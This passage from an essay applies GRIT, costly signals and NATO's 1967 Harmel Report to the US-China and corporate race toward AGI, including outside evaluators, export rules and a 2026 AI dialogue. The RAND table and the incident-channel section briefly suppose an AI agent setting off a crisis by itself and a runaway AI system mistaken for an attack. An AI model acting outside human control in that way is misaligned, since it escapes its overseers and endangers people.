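Andrew Kydd's test of a rival's aims relies on costly signals, which are gestures too risky for a dominance seeker to fake. GRIT's small steps may not work as such signals, because a step small enough for a security seeker to match safely may be just as safe for a dominance seeker to match.

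Illustrative figures show how much this matters. Suppose security seekers match a step 90 per cent of the time. If dominance seekers match it 60 per cent of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the rival is a security seeker by 90/60, or 1.5. If dominance seekers match it only 20 per cent of the time, a match multiplies the odds by 4.5. For a government that starts at even odds, the results are:

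| Step | Chance of a dominance seeker after a match | Chance of a dominance seeker after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to copy (60 per cent match) | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Expensive to copy (20 per cent match) | 18 per cent | 89 per cent |

With a shared cost of 30, the conditional strategy is best when the chance that the rival is a dominance seeker is between about 12 and 85 per cent. One match of either step leaves the chance in that range, so the government should keep checking. Two matches of the expensive step would reduce it to about 5 per cent, and the government could then stop. The cheap step would take five matches if each were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. A dominance seeker that has decided to imitate a security seeker will match the second cheap step for the same reason it matched the first, so the odds may hardly move after the first match.

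In 1985 the United States refused to stop nuclear testing. The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, and a government that wanted only security could have said the same. If such governments often refuse low-risk steps for reasons of their own, a refusal is weak evidence about a government's motives, as a match is, even though a refusal looks like much stronger evidence.

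In Lindskold and colleagues' experiment, even the competitors cooperated with GRIT. That makes GRIT useful for influencing a difficult rival but a poor test of whether a rival is difficult, since both kinds of player respond to it in the same way.

Copying is not always harmful. Suppose a dominance seeker really matches the first four steps in the schedule above, then races as soon as the government holds back completely. If the government notices within a tenth of the contest's length, it loses 2 points in that time, but it has already gained 4.5 from the period when both sides slowed, so it ends up better off than if it had raced throughout. If the rival only pretended to slow down, the government gains nothing from the early steps and loses 5 points in all. Being able to check a match therefore matters more to a government than the rival's sincerity.

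This reasoning works as long as no single step is decisive. Bidgood cites an objection by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler that GRIT has no way to ensure that a rival which behaved well over small matters will still do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater. A rival seeking dominance would wait to cheat until the largest step. In AI, a few months of full restraint by one side might let its rival pull permanently ahead, so the last steps need much better verification than the first.

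### Checkable steps in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds. A government or company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, bear an upfront cost that it can't recover, commit itself to a continuing cost, or bear a cost now that it can recoup later if it behaves as promised. Accounting for the chips in data centres is a continuing cost. Work on making models easier to interpret is closer to the last kind, since it may eventually produce a better product.

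In one of CSET's cases, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022 and released it only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Imbrie and colleagues saw this as a costly signal of restraint. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.) By Osgood's rules it was a poor initiative, because Anthropic did not announce the delay in advance or invite its competitors to do the same, and they could hardly respond to a step they did not know about.

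Other proposals from the same year include sharing reports of AI accidents and publishing documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Few of these steps would let a rival check the thing it most wants to know:

| Step | What a rival could check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model's release | The release date | Continued training and use inside the company |
| Publish safety tests | Whether the results appear, and whether others can repeat them | Tests that the developer left out |
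| Share reports of accidents | Whether publicly known accidents are included | Accidents that nobody outside noticed |
| Account for advanced chips | The number and location of declared chips | Undeclared sites |
| Admit outside evaluators | What they see and are free to report | Projects that they are not shown |

A country seeking dominance would give up little by taking most of the steps in the first three rows, since it could keep developing its next model. It would find chip accounting harder to imitate, because a country that declared its chips honestly would find it difficult to hide a large training run. Governments are also likely to resist this step most, because they fear sabotage.

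### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 two AI companies made commitments in a sequence much like the opening of GRIT. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Within days Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

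Anthropic's commitment was public and unilateral, and the other two steps gave competitors an obvious way to go further. The commitment was also small. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but can keep training models at full speed, so its regret would be modest even if no competitor followed.

For the same reason, OpenAI's pledge is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if restraint put it at a serious disadvantage. A company determined to win might well make the same promise, especially when customers and politicians are worried about safety. If, to use invented figures again, 95 per cent of cautious companies and 80 per cent of reckless ones would make it, the pledge multiplies the odds that the company is cautious by only about 1.2. A competitor could learn more from whether the evaluators can see models that the company uses only internally, whether they can publish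 bad news without permission, and whether the company can dismiss them.

The commitment may be more useful for checking later steps. If evaluators inside both companies could confirm that each had slowed a training run, either company could take a larger step with less fear of deception. Evaluators shorten the detection lag used in the regret tables, whatever the companies' motives are.

A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord could mean that outside scrutiny was spreading from company to company. It could equally mean that all six were responding to pressure from the same government, much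 as Kennedy and Khrushchev were both under pressure from the missile crisis. In either case, the companies have accepted more scrutiny, which is different from slowing down.

Companies have some advantages over states in using this method. They can sign contracts that courts will enforce, and a regulator can impose the same duty on all of them. But American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production, and the Federal Trade Commission has treated even a public invitation to make one as unlawful. Companies therefore have reason to prefer unilateral steps and to be careful how they word Osgood's invitation to reciprocate. There are also more than two companies, so if Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, a third could catch up. In 1963, no third country was close to matching either superpower.

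Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators that American companies chose. To treat their findings as evidence of American restraint, it would need its own inspectors or an independent way to verify the findings, and Washington would need the same in China.

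## The Harmel Report of 1967 as a model for hedging

Conciliatory steps like Kennedy's need support at home and among allies, which is hard to get when people disagree about the rival. NATO had this problem in the mid-1960s. The alliance existed to resist the Soviet Union, but its fifteen members no longer agreed on how dangerous the Soviets were. In December 1967 they adopted the Harmel Report, a seventeen-paragraph document that set out a policy acceptable both to those who feared the Soviet Union and to those who hoped for better relations with it.

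### An alliance in doubt

In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command, though not out of the alliance, and NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. From August 1969, when the treaty would have been in force for twenty years, any member could leave the alliance at a year's notice. The allies wanted the Harmel study partly to make sure that NATO survived past that date, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

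The Soviet threat also seemed less urgent than it had during the missile crisis. Macintyre writes in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report* that the public in NATO countries had begun to question what the organisation was for. According to the Berlin Policy Journal, the West German government feared that its allies would make their peace with the Soviet bloc and leave Germany divided.

Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister, started the study in December 1966. Klaus Schütz of West Germany and Adam Watson of Britain covered relations with the East. Paul-Henri Spaak, a former NATO secretary general, covered relations among the allies. The American diplomat Foy Kohler covered defence, and the Dutch professor C. L. Patijn covered the rest of the world. They compared their findings in October 1967 at Ditchley Park in England. According to NATO, the secretary general then circulated a draft,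 which the governments amended in November before their foreign ministers approved it.

### Two functions, and why the allies could agree on them

The Harmel Report, officially titled *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), gave NATO two main functions. The first was to "maintain adequate military strength and political solidarity to deter aggression". The second was to seek "progress towards a more stable relationship" with the Soviet bloc, in which the two sides could settle their political disputes. It described military security and détente, the relaxation of tension, as "not contradictory but complementary".

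The Harmel Report left open the question of what Moscow wanted. It said that the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence had changed the nature of the confrontation but not the basic problems. A suspicious ally and a hopeful one could each read that as agreement. The report expressed hope that the Soviet and East European governments might eventually see the advantages of a settlement, but it did not predict that they would.

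A regret table shows why this was possible. The payoffs are invented, with regrets in brackets.

| Policy | Moscow seeks dominance | Moscow seeks security | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence alone | 50 (0) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Détente alone | 0 (50) | 80 (0) | 50 |
| Both | 45 (5) | 70 (10) | 10 |

Talks with a dominance seeker waste some effort and may give it a few concessions. Weapons make a settlement with a security seeker slower and less complete. Combining weapons and talks is therefore slightly worse than the best policy for either type of opponent, but it has the highest expected value whenever the chance that Moscow seeks dominance is between about 18 and 86 per cent. An ally that put the chance at 25 per cent and one that put it at 75 per cent could both vote for it.

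NATO kept its forces throughout, whereas the conditional strategy begins with holding back. The ministers called collective defence "the necessary condition" for relaxing tensions, and thought the situation was still too unstable for even a balanced reduction of forces. The policy therefore gave more protection against a dominance seeker than the conditional strategy does, and relied on talks to show a security seeker that NATO's forces were defensive.

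### From Ostpolitik to the INF Treaty

Willy Brandt was West Germany's foreign minister when NATO adopted the report, and became chancellor in 1969. Under a policy known as Ostpolitik, his government signed treaties with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany between 1970 and 1972 that accepted Europe's existing borders in practice. American troops stayed in West Germany throughout.

The ministers promised in 1967 to study balanced force reductions. Talks on them opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in central Europe. In 1976 NATO's estimate was about 150,000 higher than the figure the Pact supplied.

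Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The Soviet Union got a declaration that Europe's borders were inviolable, while the West got advance notice of large military exercises and commitments on human rights, which dissidents in Eastern Europe later quoted against their own governments.

NATO's decision of December 1979 on medium-range missiles came closest to the 1967 formula. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe and Asia. NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and offered in the meantime to negotiate limits on both sides. The two sides had not reached an agreement when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and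 Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

The Harmel Report does not deserve credit for all of this. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr had set out the ideas behind Ostpolitik in 1963, and Macintyre finds that West Germany saw the NATO study as a chance to reinforce a policy it already had. Moscow had been proposing a European security conference since the 1950s. No member left NATO in 1969, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had given them all another reason to stay.

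The INF Treaty is the best evidence for the two-track method, because the American missiles gave NATO something to trade. But Gorbachev agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in return for 846 American ones. Since he gave up more than twice as many as he got, he probably had his own reasons for wanting the cuts, such as the failing Soviet economy.

The report's more plausible achievement was inside the alliance. It let West Germany negotiate with the Soviet Union without seeming to abandon its allies, and it let governments that accepted new missiles tell their voters that the alliance would also pursue negotiations.

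### When one track damages the other

Critics of détente thought it rewarded a dominance seeker. The Soviet Union gained recognition of its borders in 1975 and began deploying SS-20 missiles in 1976, while Team B was arguing that Soviet leaders saw American moderation as an opportunity. These events fit the critics' theory, but a security seeker that feared NATO and China might also have replaced its old missiles.

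The opposite criticism is that the new American missiles alarmed a Soviet Union that was seeking security. One of them, the Pershing II, could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. If the Soviet fear of a first strike that Hines and his colleagues reported was genuine, NATO's defence track made its second track harder to pursue for several years.

In the table, the combination would still do better than defence alone after a good deal more of this damage. The two would score the same only if détente weakened NATO's defences by another 35 points against a dominance seeker, or if the weapons took another 30 points off the value of the settlement with a security seeker.

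Sometimes one of the report's two tracks, defence and détente, helped the other. In May 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed cutting American forces in Europe by half. Days before the vote, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for talks on force reductions, and the Nixon administration argued that it would be foolish to give away troops it could bargain with. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal. Without the prospect of talks, NATO might have ended up with a weaker defence.

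### Why AI is a harder case

No writer on AI strategy seems to have proposed the Harmel Report as a model. Some proposals have a similar structure, including Mazarr's, which pairs promises not to attack with resilience at home.

The first track, defence, is hard to apply to AI. NATO's ministers wanted enough military capability "to assure the balance of forces", which both sides can have at once. If an American government decides that its security depends on a lead in AI, which only one side can have, its defence track will consist of racing, and a rival that seeks only security will race too.

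Talking while racing does only part of what the conditional strategy does. In the first regret table, the shared loss from a race is 30. If talks prevented some accidents and misunderstandings and reduced that loss to 25, the maximum regret from racing would also fall from 30 to 25, still above restraint's 20. Talks would have to cut the loss by more than a third for racing to have a smaller maximum regret than restraint, and by almost two thirds for it to have a smaller one than the conditional strategy.

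A government could instead define its first track as resilience, as *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) does. Both sides can protect their power grids and data centres at once, so resilience is closer to NATO's idea of adequate strength. It would not reassure an official who thinks the first country to reach AGI will win permanently.

NATO also had an easier time checking on its rival. American satellites could photograph missile bases, and under the INF Treaty inspectors stood at the gate of a Soviet missile factory. But the Vienna talks failed to settle how many soldiers were in central Europe. Like troop numbers, AI progress is probably harder to verify than missiles, since satellite images can reveal a data centre but not who is renting it or whether a new algorithm has made the same chips twice as useful.

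A contest for AGI may also move faster than the Cold War did. The Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20 in 1976, and the first American missiles sent in reply arrived seven years later. NATO could tolerate the delay because its other nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. In an AGI contest that lasted ten years, the same delay would be a detection lag of 0.7. With a lag that long and a shared cost of 12, the conditional strategy does worse than racing.

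### What the United States and China could cooperate on

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) examines five security problems that AGI could create and what each would lead the United States and China to do.

| Problem | Example | Incentives, according to RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A missile defence that cancels out the rival's nuclear deterrent | Competition, conflict and cooperation |
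| Systemic shifts in power | Much more effective military forces or propaganda | Competition and cooperation |
| Non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction | A terrorist group that designs a new pathogen | Cooperation |
| Artificial entities with agency | An AI agent that sets off a crisis by itself | Cooperation |
| Instability | A miscalculation that leads to war | Cooperation and competition |

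The two problems that favour only cooperation involve a danger from a third party. A rival seeking dominance has as much reason to fear a new pathogen as one seeking security, so a government can cooperate on these problems without first deciding which kind of rival it faces. For the same reason, successful cooperation would reveal little about the rival's aims.

RAND expects agreements on restraint and transparency about wonder weapons to be extremely difficult. It suggests building on the commitment the two countries' leaders made in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

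Cooperation on safety can also strengthen the rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks could help someone train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares research areas by whether they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation than most.

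Others doubt the whole second track. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that because AI could greatly increase a state's power, an agreement that one side could secretly break would be very dangerous if that side sought dominance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) also doubts that traditional arms control will be enough, although its contributors disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI.

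A government can prepare for cooperation without committing to it. A RAND author makes this case in a paper whose abstract appears in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). He starts from the premise that keeping the option of engaging with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort to preserve it. Such preparation has option value in diplomacy, much like building the means to halt before deciding whether to do so.

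### The dialogue and the export controls

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A few days earlier, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that teams from the two countries had discussed AI during trade consultations. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the new dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

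Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, explained the plan on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Within a week his own department had helped to tighten the limits on China's access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which the Commerce Department issued. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers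 now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because Chinese companies have used chips abroad, a count of the chips inside China would be a poor measure of Chinese AI.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and, according to the Chinese account, pledged to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Xi did not walk away, however, as the Soviet negotiators had in 1983. He may have hoped that good relations with Trump would prevent further restrictions.

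Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. He treated the race as a separate matter, saying "We must stay ahead" in an interview quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players who believed something similar wanted the most aggressive response to China.

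The agreement on military AI is weak evidence of either side's intentions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements after the meeting included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The incident channel could do more, since a prompt warning might stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There appear to be no public reports of a separate dialogue session in November, so the summit may have served as the promised exchange.

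Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that when leaders endorse cooperation without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, they get "a channel rather than a process". In 1967, NATO's ministers assigned the detailed work to their permanent council. Washington and Beijing have no such joint body for AI and rely heavily on meetings between Trump and Xi. About two weeks before the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, Trump said Xi would attend, the Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).
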